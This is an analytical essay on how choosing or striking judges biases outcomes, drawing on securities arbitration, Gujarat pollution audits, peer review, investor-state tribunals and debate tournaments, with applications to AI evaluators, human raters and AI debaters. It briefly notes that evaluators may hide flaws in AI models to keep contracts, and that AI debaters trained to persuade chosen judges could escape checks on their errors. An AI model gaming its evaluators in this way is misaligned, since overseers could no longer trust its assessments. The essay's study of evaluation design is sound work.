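Unlike jurors, who serve once, arbitrators are paid only when parties choose them, so they have to think about how each decision will look to the parties in their next case. Raters and outside evaluators who depend on repeat work are in much the same position. Strikes can therefore affect how judges decide, as well as who gets to judge.

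### Why arbitrators might all decide alike

Economists first saw this as good news. Ashenfelter (1987) argued that the usual ways of selecting arbitrators should make their decisions "statistically exchangeable", meaning that knowing which arbitrator has a case does not help predict the award.

Suppose a union and an employer disagree about a pay rise, and most arbitrators would award 4 percent. Employers will strike an arbitrator who usually awards 6 percent, and unions will strike one who usually awards 2 percent. Both arbitrators can get more work by moving towards 4 percent. If every arbitrator does this, it no longer matters much who gets the case. *Examing arbitrator exchangeability in Major League Baseball* (Marburger, 2018) describes the same idea for baseball players' salaries, where arbitrators try to blend in with one another because they want to be rehired.

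Disputes between unions and employers offer some support for this. Ashenfelter and Bloom, in *Models of Arbitrator Behavior*, studied police pay disputes in New Jersey, some of which used final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator has to pick one side's offer as it stands. Ashenfelter and Bloom concluded that the arbitrators were impartial, even though unions won a large share of the final-offer cases, and were applying the same standards they used when they could set any award they liked. The threat of being vetoed was also real. Bloom and Cavanagh, in their study of New Jersey arbitrators discussed earlier, found that unions and employers each preferred arbitrators who seemed to have favoured their side before.

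However, arbitrators can all decide alike and still be wrong. If the whole profession undervalues some kind of work, every award for that work will be too low, and an arbitrator who notices the mistake will lose business by correcting it. An evaluator who finds a flaw in an AI model that all her competitors have missed would have the same reason not to report it.

The theory also needs both sides to know which arbitrators to strike, as unions and employers usually do.

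### Equal strikes, unequal knowledge

Suppose five judges have leanings of −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, where judges with positive scores favour a company and those with negative scores favour its critic. Each side can strike two judges. If both sides know the judges' leanings, the neutral judge remains, like the middle evaluator in the earlier example.

Now suppose only the company knows the judges' leans. It strikes the judges at −2 and −1, while the critic strikes two of the other three at random. The remaining judge's lean is equally likely to be 0, +1 or +2, so the expected lean is +1. Even though both sides have the same number of strikes, the critic would do better with no strikes and a random draw from all five judges, which has an expected lean of 0.

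Giving both sides more strikes increases the expected lean toward the company. If the judge is drawn at random from whoever is left, the expected lean is +0.5 with one strike each and +1 with two. A longer list reduces the lean because the company can remove only a small part of the critic's end. With nine judges spread evenly from −2 to +2 and two strikes each, the expected lean falls from +1 to +0.5.

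### What happened in securities arbitration

Disputes between American investors and their brokers come close to this example. Almost every brokerage contract requires customers to take disputes to arbitration, which the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) runs. For each seat on a panel, a computer draws a random list of names, usually ten in the period studied. The parties then use veto-rank. Most customers do this once in their lives, while brokerage firms do it repeatedly, and some firms reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike.

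Egan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019 and compared each arbitrator's awards with those of other arbitrators in similar cases at the same place and time. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of what the customer had asked for, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

For 536 cases, the data also include the full lists from which the parties chose. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50 percent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. The lists were random, so this difference must have arisen after the parties saw the names.

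The evidence as a whole points fairly clearly to an information advantage. Arbitrators who award less might instead be better at the job, so that both sides want them, but two other findings make that less likely. Until 2007, each party could strike as many names as it wanted. When FINRA set a limit of four, the firms' advantage fell by more than half, as one would expect if it came from knowing whom to strike. Compared with customers who represented themselves, customers with lawyers who specialised in securities arbitration also got arbitrators whose typical awards were about 8 points higher, though customers who hire specialists may differ in other ways.

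If every arbitrator lowers awards to avoid being struck by firms, comparing arbitrators with one another won't reveal that part of the firms' advantage. Egan and colleagues therefore built a model in which each arbitrator has her own view of a fair award but can depart from it to get more work. Her discomfort at doing so limits how far she will go.

If arbitrators cared only about money, each would try to be slightly friendlier to firms than the rest, until all of them were as friendly as possible. They would then be perfectly interchangeable and thoroughly biased, so finding that judges decide alike doesn't prove that they are fair.

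The model gives these average awards, as a share of what customers asked for:

| Selection of arbitrators | Average award |
|---|---|
| Current system | 53% |
| Random assignment, no say for either party | 61% |
| Strikes, with all customers as well informed as firms | about 60% |

The difference between the first two rows is worth about $60,000 to the average customer. About 60 percent of it comes from firms being better than customers at striking arbitrators, and the other 40 percent comes from arbitrators competing to please firms.

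Hiring an expert removes only part of a customer's disadvantage. She may then strike arbitrators as well as the firm does, but everyone on her list has already learned to please firms because so few customers are well informed. If all customers were, arbitrators would have no reason to favor firms. Each informed customer therefore helps the others a little, without being compensated for it.

The 50 percent figure comes from actual lists, but the $60,000 and the 40 percent depend on the model, which assumes that customers know nothing about individual arbitrators and infers arbitrators' views of fairness from their behaviour. The estimate of how much arbitrators will change their awards for money rests mainly on the 2007 rule change, after which awards rose by about 5 points. The study also has no list of correct awards, so it can show that strikes moved awards towards firms, but not that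 61 percent would be closer to what customers deserved.

### Why more strikes and higher pay can backfire

Reformers have proposed giving both parties more strikes and paying arbitrators more. These ideas make sense if both sides are well informed, because arbitrators then get more work by staying near the middle. Egan and colleagues estimated what would happen when only firms are informed.

| Change | Effect on the average award, in percentage points |
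|---|---|
| Six strikes each instead of four | −6 |
| Fifteen names on the list instead of ten | +3.7 |
| Both changes together | −0.7 |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | −6 |
| Cut the fee by a quarter | about +1 |

Extra strikes hurt customers in two ways. Firms use theirs to remove more of the arbitrators who give large awards, while customers waste theirs. Arbitrators also favour firms more because they know they are more likely to be struck. FINRA adopted the longer list and the extra strikes together in 2017, and in the model their effects roughly cancel out.

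Higher pay hurts because an arbitrator who isn't chosen for a case loses more money. Arbitrators earned about $1,200 for a typical case, and the model implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by a percentage point for an extra $100. Doubling the fee would therefore make arbitrators favor whichever side strikes with better information even more, which would cost the average customer about $45,000.

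Even here, strikes had the benefit of making awards less variable, with a standard deviation 24 percent lower than under random assignment. A customer who was very afraid of drawing a hostile arbitrator might accept a somewhat lower average award in return.

### Could a fair judge rule wrongly to look fair?

Klement and Neeman (2013), in *Does Information about Arbitrators’ Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?*, showed that an obvious remedy, giving both sides every arbitrator's record, can make decisions less accurate even when both sides are equally informed.

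In their model, each arbitrator can hear up to two disputes. Some arbitrators are biased and always rule for the same side, such as employers. The others know the right answer and prefer to give it, but they also want to be hired again. The parties have a rough idea of how likely each arbitrator is to be biased, perhaps from her career. Each side is right in half of the disputes.

Klement and Neeman compare three arrangements. In the first, the parties get a random arbitrator and have no veto. In the second, they get a list of three arbitrators, each side vetoes one, and nobody can see past decisions. The third is the same as the second, except that both sides can see who won each arbitrator's earlier case.

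When some arbitrators may favour employers and others employees, letting each side veto arbitrators without seeing their past rulings has no drawback. Each side removes the arbitrator most likely to be biased against it, so the kind of arbitrator least likely to be biased hears more cases. Fair arbitrators still rule correctly because nobody will see their decisions, so ruling differently wouldn't help them get chosen again. This is always better than choosing arbitrators at random if some are more likely to be biased than others.

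When parties can see an arbitrator's past rulings, even a fair arbitrator has a reason to rule for the wrong side. Suppose the parties think there is a 20 percent chance that a new arbitrator always rules for employers. In her first case, the employer is right. If she rules for the employer, the parties' estimate that she is biased rises to 33 percent, because a biased arbitrator would always rule this way and a fair one would do so half the time. If she rules for the employee, their estimate falls to zero, because a biased arbitrator would never do that.

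Suppose the wrong ruling would raise her chance of being picked from her next list from 20 to 45 percent, and that she values the satisfaction of a correct decision at 1 and the fee at F. If she rules wrongly, she loses 1 now but adds 25 percentage points to her chance of a second case, which is worth 1 + F because she can decide that one correctly. She gains overall if 0.25 × (1 + F) is more than 1, so a fee worth more than 3 can lead a fair person to rule wrongly.

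The problem also reinforces itself. Once the parties expect fair newcomers to rule against employers, a newcomer who honestly rules for an employer looks certain to be biased.

Records can make decisions much less accurate. Suppose every new arbitrator has a 20 percent chance of being biased toward one side or the other. Without records, 90 percent of decisions are correct, since even biased arbitrators are right half the time by chance. With records and very high fees, fair newcomers always rule against the side they are suspected of favouring, so newcomers as a group are right only half the time. Records help the parties choose better among experienced arbitrators, but with these numbers Klement and Neeman's formulas still give an overall accuracy of about 72 percent.

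If fees are low, almost all fair arbitrators rule honestly. Records then improve the choice of arbitrators and do little harm.

The results change again if all the bias runs in one direction. This could happen if employers choose the company that supplies the arbitrators, and the company drops anyone who tends to rule against them. Employees then veto the arbitrator most likely to be biased, and employers veto the one most likely to be fair. Suppose six in ten arbitrators have a 70 percent chance of being biased towards employers and the rest have a 10 percent chance. An arbitrator picked at random has a 46 percent chance of being biased. If each side instead vetoes one of three, the remaining arbitrator has a 49 percent chance, which is slightly worse. If the proportions are reversed, the vetoes lower the chance from 34 to 31 percent.

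| Direction of possible bias | Other conditions | Most accurate arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Either side | Low fee | Veto with records |
| Either side | High fee | Veto without records, at least in some cases |
| One side only | Most arbitrators probably fair | Veto without records; with a low fee, records make no difference |
| One side only | Most arbitrators probably biased | Random draw |

Klement and Neeman proved the result for high fees only where all newcomers are equally suspect. With other mixes of arbitrators, the better selection might make up for the wrong rulings. They also point out that when all the bias favors one side, giving only the disadvantaged side a veto would avoid the problem. Harawa similarly argues for letting defendants keep their strikes while prosecutors lose theirs.

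Real arbitrators may behave better or worse than those in the model, where biased arbitrators never hide their bias. In practice, biased arbitrators may rule fairly for a while to get more work. Klement and Neeman suggest that a high fee combined with open records could encourage them to do so if most arbitrators are biased. They recommend open records and the lowest possible fee if most arbitrators are fair.

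All these problems arise because the records show only who won. If the parties could see whether earlier decisions had been correct, a fair arbitrator would build the best record by deciding correctly. Klement and Neeman say that such information would be unambiguously helpful but is rarely available in arbitration. The information is much easier to get when a judge's work can be measured again.

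### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have to pay for an annual environmental audit. They used to choose the auditors themselves. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

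In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

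Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Many were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than a very clean result. For particulates, auditors reported violations at 7 percent of plants, but 59 percent were actually in violation, according to Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent.

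Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant had not hired them, so better auditors joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement. Plants responded to the more honest reports by cutting their emissions, by 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the economists' own research network.

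The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was often too little to cover the measurements. Random assignment wouldn't help much if auditors still couldn't afford to do the work. Without checks, a plant could bribe even a randomly assigned auditor. Checks would be weaker if auditors could still win customers with a reputation for leniency.

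This also compared one-sided choice with no choice. Nobody gave the factories' neighbours a right to strike auditors, so we don't know whether that would have worked as well. Neighbours who knew little about the auditors would probably have been at the same disadvantage as the brokers' customers.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits whom. Factories still pay, but the price is fixed. National rules issued in 2025 also provide for random selection, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. But Mongabay India reported that the rules leave the method of payment to later guidelines, and that companies may also hire auditors to check their own compliance.

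### Paying AI evaluators

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators, so AI evaluation today is closer to Gujarat's old system. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* cited the Gujarat experiment in 2024 and warned that the hope of repeat business threatens the independence of auditors chosen this way.

Fees that don't depend on the findings are not enough to prevent this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that an auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access to the models, depends on a favourable report. The concern about access applies even to an evaluator that takes no payment, such as METR, because it needs access to do its work.

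Auditors in other industries often limit how much they earn from any one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent of their annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six AI companies would get almost 17 percent from each, which is over either limit. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that the small number of companies makes such limits difficult, and calls for progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommended having a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund.

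Letting a critic strike evaluators would be a weaker remedy. A critic who knew which evaluators were the most lenient could keep them out, but the rest would still want the company's next contract.

### Paying and protecting raters

Unlike an arbitrator, a rater makes thousands of small judgments, so losing the work on one dispute hardly affects her income, but losing a whole category of work does. If campaigns could strike raters from all political questions because of their past ratings, raters might start to protect their records as Klement and Neeman's arbitrators do.

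Suppose a rater labels 100 chatbot answers as leaning left or right, and 70 of them lean left. If she labels them all correctly, her record is 70 to 30. The left-wing campaign sees this record, decides she is biased and vetoes her. For a 50 to 50 record, she would have to mislabel at least 20 answers, which would hide the slant the developer had asked her to measure.

Publishing the totals would therefore be a bad idea. It would be better to publish how accurately she judges questions with known answers, and whether she marks mirrored political answers by the same standard. She can improve that record by being careful and consistent. Both campaigns should receive it in a form they can use. FINRA already gives customers a list of each arbitrator's earlier cases, but Egan and colleagues think few customers would manage to work out from it who is friendly to the industry. A developer with a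 data team would have a similar advantage over a small campaign if both received the same million raw ratings.

Hiding raters' identities can remove the advantage one side gets from knowing them better. If neither side can connect a rater with her past work, neither can tell whom to strike, and the expected lean is the same as in a random draw. The developer often collects the ratings and pays for them, so a separate agency would have to hold the names. The agency could give each rater a new code number for every dispute and show both sides only her accuracy and consistency scores. Raters would then gain nothing from a reputation for favoring one side.

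An agency could also protect raters' pay by guaranteeing them a certain amount of work, assigning it at random and paying them the same whether or not a party had struck them from a dispute. The developer and its critics could both contribute to the fund that pays the raters. Raters could still lose their places for failing tests of accuracy, but not for holding opinions that annoyed a campaign.

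Flat pay rewards a rater who clicks at random as much as one who reads every answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied bonuses for people who compare AI answers. They mixed in "golden questions" to check the raters' work. These questions need highly certain answers and must look like ordinary questions, since raters could otherwise be careful only when they recognised a test. In experiments, golden questions were better than standard survey attention checks at revealing how raters behaved.

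This evidence is about careless raters rather than partisan ones, and the proposals about strikes and anonymity are extrapolated from arbitration and auditing. Golden questions also need an answer key, and on a subject like abortion, a bonus for picking the "better" answer would pay raters to agree with whoever wrote the test. The bonus should therefore depend only on whether raters treat mirrored answers alike.

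## Is it better for each side to appoint its own judge?

A party that knows little about the candidates will waste its strikes, but if it appoints its own judge, it only has to know one person it trusts. Disputes between companies from different countries, or between foreign investors and governments, usually go to a tribunal of three arbitrators. Each side names one, and the two appointees or the parties agree on a neutral chair. If they can't agree, an arbitration institution chooses the chair. Two votes are usually enough to decide the outcome.

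Letting each side appoint its own judge began partly as a protection against bias, according to Rogers (2023) in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (*Harvard International Law Journal*). Neither side wanted the other's national courts to judge it, and each wanted someone on the tribunal who understood its own legal culture. But the practice can produce very partisan judges. When a six-member tribunal settled the border between Alaska and Canada, the United States named three members. One was its serving Secretary of War, and another had already publicly endorsed the American position.

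### Selection and affiliation

A judge appointed by one side may favour that side for two reasons. The side may have picked her because she already sympathised with it (a selection effect), or she may lean towards it because it picked her (an affiliation effect).

Suppose the average arbitrator would order a government to pay an investor's legal costs in 50 percent of cases. The investor appoints an arbitrator who would do so in 65 percent of cases, and knowing who appointed her raises that to 85 percent. Selection then accounts for 15 points of her lean toward the investor, and affiliation for 20. Records of past cases would show only the combined 35 points, because parties don't choose their arbitrators at random.

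Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated the two effects with a survey experiment. Arbitration professionals read about an imaginary dispute and said how the parties should divide the costs. Some learned that a particular party had appointed them, while others had a blind appointment and did not know who had chosen them. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so selection could not explain a difference between the groups. Among 266 participants, those who knew that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay, according to *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post about the project.

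This is good evidence that affiliation effects exist, but their size in real cases is uncertain. Arbitrators have wide discretion over costs and may have less room to favour a party when deciding who was right. Rogers quotes the researcher Susan Franck's objection that a short survey is very different from living with a case for two or three years. Sympathy for the weaker party or a wish to get on with colleagues might also offset the effect. But the effect could be larger in real cases, because a real appointee may hope for more work, while the participants had nothing to gain from pleasing an imaginary party.

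### What blind appointment can and cannot remove

Under blind appointment, each party still chooses an arbitrator, but the arbitrators don't learn which party chose them. In the example above, this would lower the chance of a ruling for the investor from 85 to 65 percent. The chance would stay above 50 percent because the investor would have picked someone sympathetic.

The International Institute for Conflict Prevention and Resolution (CPR), an arbitration body, has a rule of this kind. According to Aceris Law's *Screening Arbitrator Appointments* (2017), CPR sends both parties a list of candidates, each party ranks its top three, and nobody may tell the candidates who chose them. No reported case had used the rule by then. One practical difficulty is that parties often like to interview an arbitrator before appointing her, which would reveal who chose her.

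An arbitrator who usually rules for investors can guess which side appointed her, even without an interview. *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* (2016) calls blinding promising compared with the alternatives but accepts it may correct only part of the bias.

Blinding would be easier with AI raters, who don't have to meet the parties. An independent agency could collect each campaign's nominations and send the raters their work without saying who had nominated them. But Esther, who opposes abortion in every case, could easily guess which campaign had nominated her. Blinding works best for appointees without well-known views, and campaigns are least likely to appoint those people.

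### What dissents show about appointees

Much of the argument over party appointment concerns dissents, because they are among the few signs of how individual arbitrators voted. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (Van den Berg, 2015) reports a survey of about 150 decisions in disputes between investors and governments. Party appointees wrote separate opinions in 34 of them, and in every case the appointee had been chosen by the losing side. Van den Berg worries that losing parties now expect their appointees to dissent.

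Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, found a weaker pattern in a larger set of cases completed by 2022. Only 14 percent of the cases had a dissent. In their first dissents, investors' appointees favoured the investor 70 percent of the time, and governments' appointees favoured the government 76 percent of the time. The difference from van den Berg's figure may come from which cases the researchers chose or how they classified the opinions.

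A fairly small bias toward the appointing side can produce figures like these. Suppose that in hard cases each appointee votes for her own side 60 percent of the time, independently of the other. Both vote for their own sides in 36 percent of cases, and the one the chair disagrees with then dissents in favour of the side that appointed her. Both vote against their own sides in 16 percent of cases, and the one who dissents does so against the side that appointed her. So 36 of every 52 dissents by appointees, or 69 percent, favour the appointing side. This shows that dissents can make appointees look more partisan than they are, but it isn't an estimate of real arbitrators' bias, because they discuss cases and often agree.

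Rogers thinks most of the evidence of bias is deeply flawed. She objects that the dissent studies count every separate opinion as a dissent. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt*, for instance, Egypt's appointee agreed with the award against Egypt except on how often the interest should compound. Rogers argues that such an opinion could make it harder for the losing side to challenge the award, since its own appointee has endorsed nearly all of it. She also points out that about 80 percent of these tribunals are unanimous. If appointees were simply partisans, the loser's appointee would dissent every time.

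These criticisms weaken the case against party appointment but don't refute it. They leave open van den Berg's question of why the winner's appointee never dissented in his sample. Unanimity doesn't prove impartiality, because an appointee may join the majority in return for a smaller award. Selection or affiliation could also matter in close cases without deciding every vote.

Dissenting also seems to affect careers. Peinhardt and Miller followed 472 arbitrators through 4,472 appointments, including work as lawyers and expert witnesses. After a first dissent in favour of an investor, arbitrators were 19 percentage points more likely to be an investor's appointee in their next role. For dissents in favour of governments, the corresponding difference was 27 points. But dissenters were about 17 points less likely to become chairs. These are correlations, and parties may already have known the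 arbitrators' views. Still, the pattern suggests that parties reward partisanship in their own appointees but avoid it in a chair.

### When authors choose their own reviewers

Scientific journals often let authors suggest reviewers or ask the editor to avoid certain people. Unlike in arbitration, no opponent appoints a second reviewer to balance the first.

Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, studied 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89 percent of papers whose authors had suggested all the reviewers, 79 percent when the authors had suggested some, and 67 percent when the editor had found them all.

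The 22-point gap doesn't show that friendly reviewers got that many more papers accepted. Suggested reviewers may have known the subject better and recognised good work. They were also less likely to agree to review, so those who did may have been the ones who liked the paper. The papers may also have differed. To reduce the effect of those differences, the researchers compared reviewers of the same paper, using a scale with equal steps between rejection, major revision, minor revision and acceptance. Suggested reviewers were still more favourable, but the gap was 0.22 points on this scale, down from 0.36 across all papers.

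Authors also seem to have known which reviewers would score their papers low. Editors rarely invited reviewers the authors had opposed, but those who did review scored papers 0.80 points lower than editor-chosen reviewers of the same papers. That comparison covers only 42 papers, and it can't show whether the opposed reviewers were unfair or had spotted real faults.

Research on grants supports the same conclusion. In *Gender and other potential biases in peer review*, Severin, Martins and colleagues (2020) analysed 38,250 reviews for the Swiss National Science Foundation. Reviewers nominated by applicants gave scores 0.53 points higher than other reviewers on a six-point scale, or 0.49 points higher after adjustment for research field and other factors. The foundation has since stopped letting applicants nominate reviewers.

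Author-suggested reviewers have a less consistent effect on final decisions. *How many submissions are needed to discover friendly suggested reviewers?* cites studies that found no effect on acceptance. Editors may discount friendly reviews, much as a chair may discount a partisan arbitrator's views. At two journals examined in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers*, final decisions followed the recommendations of non-author-suggested reviewers more closely than those of author-suggested reviewers.

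Excluding authors' friends would not remove all of the selection effect. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, 2018) found that *PLOS ONE* reviewers gave higher scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-authorship network, even when the links were distant and the reviewer had little to gain from favouritism. Teplitskiy attributes much of the effect to schools of thought that disagree about what counts as sound science. An author can therefore gain an advantage by suggesting a reviewer she has never met who shares her approach.

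### When partisan votes cancel out

Letting each side appoint a judge prevents one side from controlling the choice, but it may leave only one vote that matters. Suppose a neutral judge is right in 80 percent of disputes over whether a chatbot's factual answer is correct. If two partisan appointees join that judge and always vote for their own sides, their votes cancel out and the panel is also right 80 percent of the time. With three neutral judges who are each that accurate and make mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 90 percent of the time.

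Partisans do better if they sometimes admit their side is wrong. In the table, they are assumed to vote for their own side whenever it is right.

| Panel | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One neutral judge | 80% |
| Neutral chair, two partisans who never concede | 80% |
| Neutral chair, two partisans who concede 30% of the time when wrong | 86% |
| Three neutral judges | 90% |

To match three neutral judges, the partisans would have to either concede nearly half the time when their side was wrong or give the chair information that raised her accuracy from 80 to 90 percent.

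Partisan ratings don't cancel out so neatly when a developer trains a reward model on all of them. Suppose 50 raters from one camp prefer answer A, 50 from the other prefer B, and ten neutral raters prefer A by eight to two. A wins 58 to 52. With the training formula and penalty used earlier, the finished model would give A about 63 times in 100. If the developer had used only the ten neutral raters, the model would give A more than 99 times in 100. The partisans dilute the neutral raters' preference, which is harmful if A is the correct answer to a factual question. On a question of values, a less one-sided result might be an advantage.

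### Who picks the chair?

If the partisan judges' votes cancel out, a developer that appoints the chair controls the verdict even though each campaign has a seat. The chair's background may matter even without deliberate favouritism. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) examines 37,073 applications to the European Research Council. In the first round, reviewers who shared an applicant's citizenship and country of work scored the same project 0.16 points higher on a five-point scale than other reviewers did. Applicants were also more likely to pass that round if the panel's chair shared their country or citizenship, though this second finding is only a correlation.

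In investment disputes, the parties, their appointees or an institution may choose the chair, as van den Berg explains elsewhere. If the two appointees have to agree on a chair, a side that likes the institution's usual choices has a reason to hold out so that the institution chooses instead.

An institution's choice also depends on who wrote its list. When ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, fills an empty seat, it must choose from a panel of nearly 300 people. Member governments nominate almost all of them, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. Governments are usually the defendants in these cases, so investors could fairly complain that one side writes the list. The bias may be smaller than it looks, because many governments also want to protect their own citizens' investments abroad.

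Abolishing party appointment doesn't avoid the problem, because someone must still appoint the judges. *Party-Appointed Arbitrators No More* (Sardinha, 2018) describes EU agreements with Canada, Vietnam and Singapore that replace party appointment with a two-tier tribunal system. According to Rogers, South Africa has warned that countries would compete for the few seats on a permanent investment court and that political power would influence who got them. For an AI panel, both campaigns could choose the chair by striking names from a neutral list, which would at least stop the developer from choosing alone.

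### What partisan members can still add

Rogers defends party appointees as a check on groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree stops its members from considering obvious objections. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate to challenge whatever the others agree on. A party's appointee has a natural reason to do this. She can also explain her side's point of view and counter the other appointee's arguments.

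The two campaigns' appointees could help the chair in the same way when judging a chatbot's answer about abortion. Alba might notice that it describes her side's main argument in terms only an opponent would use, and Esther might notice that it leaves out a religious objection. If Esther still says the answer treats her side fairly, the chair should give her opinion more weight than the same opinion from Alba.

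But the appointees don't need votes to do any of this. The campaigns could present their arguments before the panel meets, but they would miss any mistakes the chair made afterwards. It might be better to let one representative of each campaign attend the discussion, read the draft verdict and publish a dissent, while three neutral judges vote.

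## What has happened when human debaters chose their own judges?

College debaters in the United States have helped to choose their judges for more than 20 years, so they are a close human counterpart to AI debaters with the right to strike judges. Many tournaments use mutual preference judging, in which teams rate and strike judges in advance and software then looks for a judge whom both sides rated alike. The judges decide who argued better, and there is no answer key, so the tournaments can't show whether chosen judges are more accurate. But they show how debaters use this power, and coaches have seen how it affects the debaters' arguments.

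### How teams rate judges

A school debate league set out a simple version of the system in FGCCFL's *Mutual Preference Judging*, for a trial in the 2024–25 season. Each team rates the judges through its coach, on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Share of judges | In a pool of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | at least 50% | 20 or more |
| B | Acceptable | at most 50% | 20 or fewer |
| C | Marginal | at most 20% | 8 or fewer |
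| S | Strike | at most 10% | 4 or fewer |

A team that leaves the form blank in effect gives every judge an A. Other tournaments use more tiers, or ask teams to rank every judge from first to last. Tabroom's *Prefs*, a manual for tournament software, covers both methods.

The software puts equal ratings ahead of high ones. Suppose three judges are free for a debate. The first team gave Fay an A and Greg a B, the second gave Fay a B and Greg an A, and both gave Hana a C. The software picks Hana, although both teams would have preferred either Fay or Greg. This is inefficient by the standard that de Clippel and colleagues set for arbitration. A coin toss between Fay and Greg would also have favoured neither team in advance. The argument for Hana is that a coin toss would still leave one team arguing in front of the other's favourite.

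### The case for letting teams choose

Jim Menick, a coach who has assigned judges at several large tournaments, defended the system in *Mutual Judge Preference is a Good Thing*, a 2013 article in the debate magazine Rostrum. Tournaments want their best judges in the most important rounds, so someone has to decide who the best judges are. Originally, one or two staff members decided according to their own prejudices. Some tournaments then averaged the ratings of all the teams, which let the majority impose its taste. Menick prefers to let the two teams in each debate decide, and argues that if both rate a judge equally, any bias should even out.

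That last step works only if both teams know the judge about equally well, and at first they often didn't. In Lincoln–Douglas debate, a one-on-one format, competitors on the national circuit rated all the judges, while those with a more traditional style often rated none. The software followed the ratings of whichever side had filled in the form, so a traditional debater could end up in front of her opponent's favourite judge, much as brokerage customers did in arbitration. Tournaments responded by making coaches label their own judges as circuit, traditional or newcomer. A team with no inside knowledge could then rate the judges sensibly in a few minutes.

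In the National Debate Coaches Association's *Some interesting statistics on MJP in LD* (2014), Menick later counted how often the system found a match in 2,928 preliminary rounds of Lincoln–Douglas debate at four large tournaments. Teams had put 18 percent of the judges in each of five tiers and struck another 8 percent. The judge was in both sides' top tier in 2,538 rounds, or 87 percent, and in both sides' second tier in another 132. Some competitors had rated no judges, which makes a match automatic, but Menick's quick comparisons suggested that this made little difference.

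A high match rate doesn't require much agreement about which judges are good. If there are 50 judges and each side puts nine in its top tier at random, the two sides will share at least one top-tier judge 86 percent of the time. But another debate may need that judge in the same round, so random ratings would probably produce fewer matches than Menick found. Policy debate, in which teams argue about government policy, has a different mix of judges and may have a different match rate.

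Menick had insisted on equal ratings in cases like Hana's, even when that meant a judge from both sides' third tier or lower. After the count showed how few rounds were affected, he conceded that it made little sense to force a judge on two debaters who both disliked her. One suggested compromise was a judge from one side's second tier and the other's third, so that neither side got a favourite.

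Teams can also submit false ratings to gain an advantage. In *In which we present three things you should know about Mutual Judge Preferences* (2017), Menick reported that opponents fairly regularly had no judge they rated equally, and guessed that some teams were rating judges falsely. He thought this was a poor strategy because a team must use the same form against every possible opponent. As with veto-rank, misreporting preferences helps only if a team can predict the other side's choices. Two AI debaters that met repeatedly, or were copies of the same model, could predict each other much better.

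### Playing to a friendly audience

Teams often choose judges who like their kind of argument. In college policy debate, some teams argue about the merits of a specific plan, while others prefer critiques, which attack the assumptions behind the plan or the debate itself. By 2003, coaches who opposed mutual preference judging were complaining that the two camps often submitted nearly opposite forms, each striking judges the other had rated A. Some teams almost never met a judge from the other camp.

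These coaches thought that the separation made arguments more extreme. A team that doesn't have to worry about getting an unsympathetic judge can drop everything that only such a judge would want to hear. There were stories of college debaters who danced or displayed art instead of debating the policy, and of others who more or less refused to answer critiques. The coaches also worried that students were learning to look down on intelligent judges without specialist training. When a judge can't follow a very fast speech, the students blame the judge instead of learning to explain themselves. The coaches suggested instead allowing a few strikes to exclude judges who were lazy, drunk or abusive.

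Letting teams choose judges can change whom they have to persuade. Suppose a quarter of the judges favour plans, a quarter favour critiques and half are open to both. A plan team has six debates, three against other plan teams and three against critique teams. With random judges, it would face a critique judge in one or two of the six. If teams choose, it could have a plan judge whenever it debates another plan team and an open-minded judge whenever it debates a critique team, so it would never have to persuade a critique judge.

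Menick expects debates between the camps to have the opposite effect. When both sides rate the judges, they are likely to get someone neither considers a top choice, and both have to adapt to her. His tournaments assign the best-liked judges to competitors who are close to elimination, so undefeated ones often have to persuade judges from their second or third tier. The effect on arguments therefore depends partly on how often the camps meet and on which competitors get priority for the judges they prefer. The evidence for both effects comes from coaches' impressions, and the two styles might have diverged even if debaters had no say in who judged them.

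The risk could be greater for AI debaters, because training rewards whatever persuades their judges. If strikes removed every judge who checks arithmetic, training would do little to discourage arithmetic errors.

### Who is missing from the panels?

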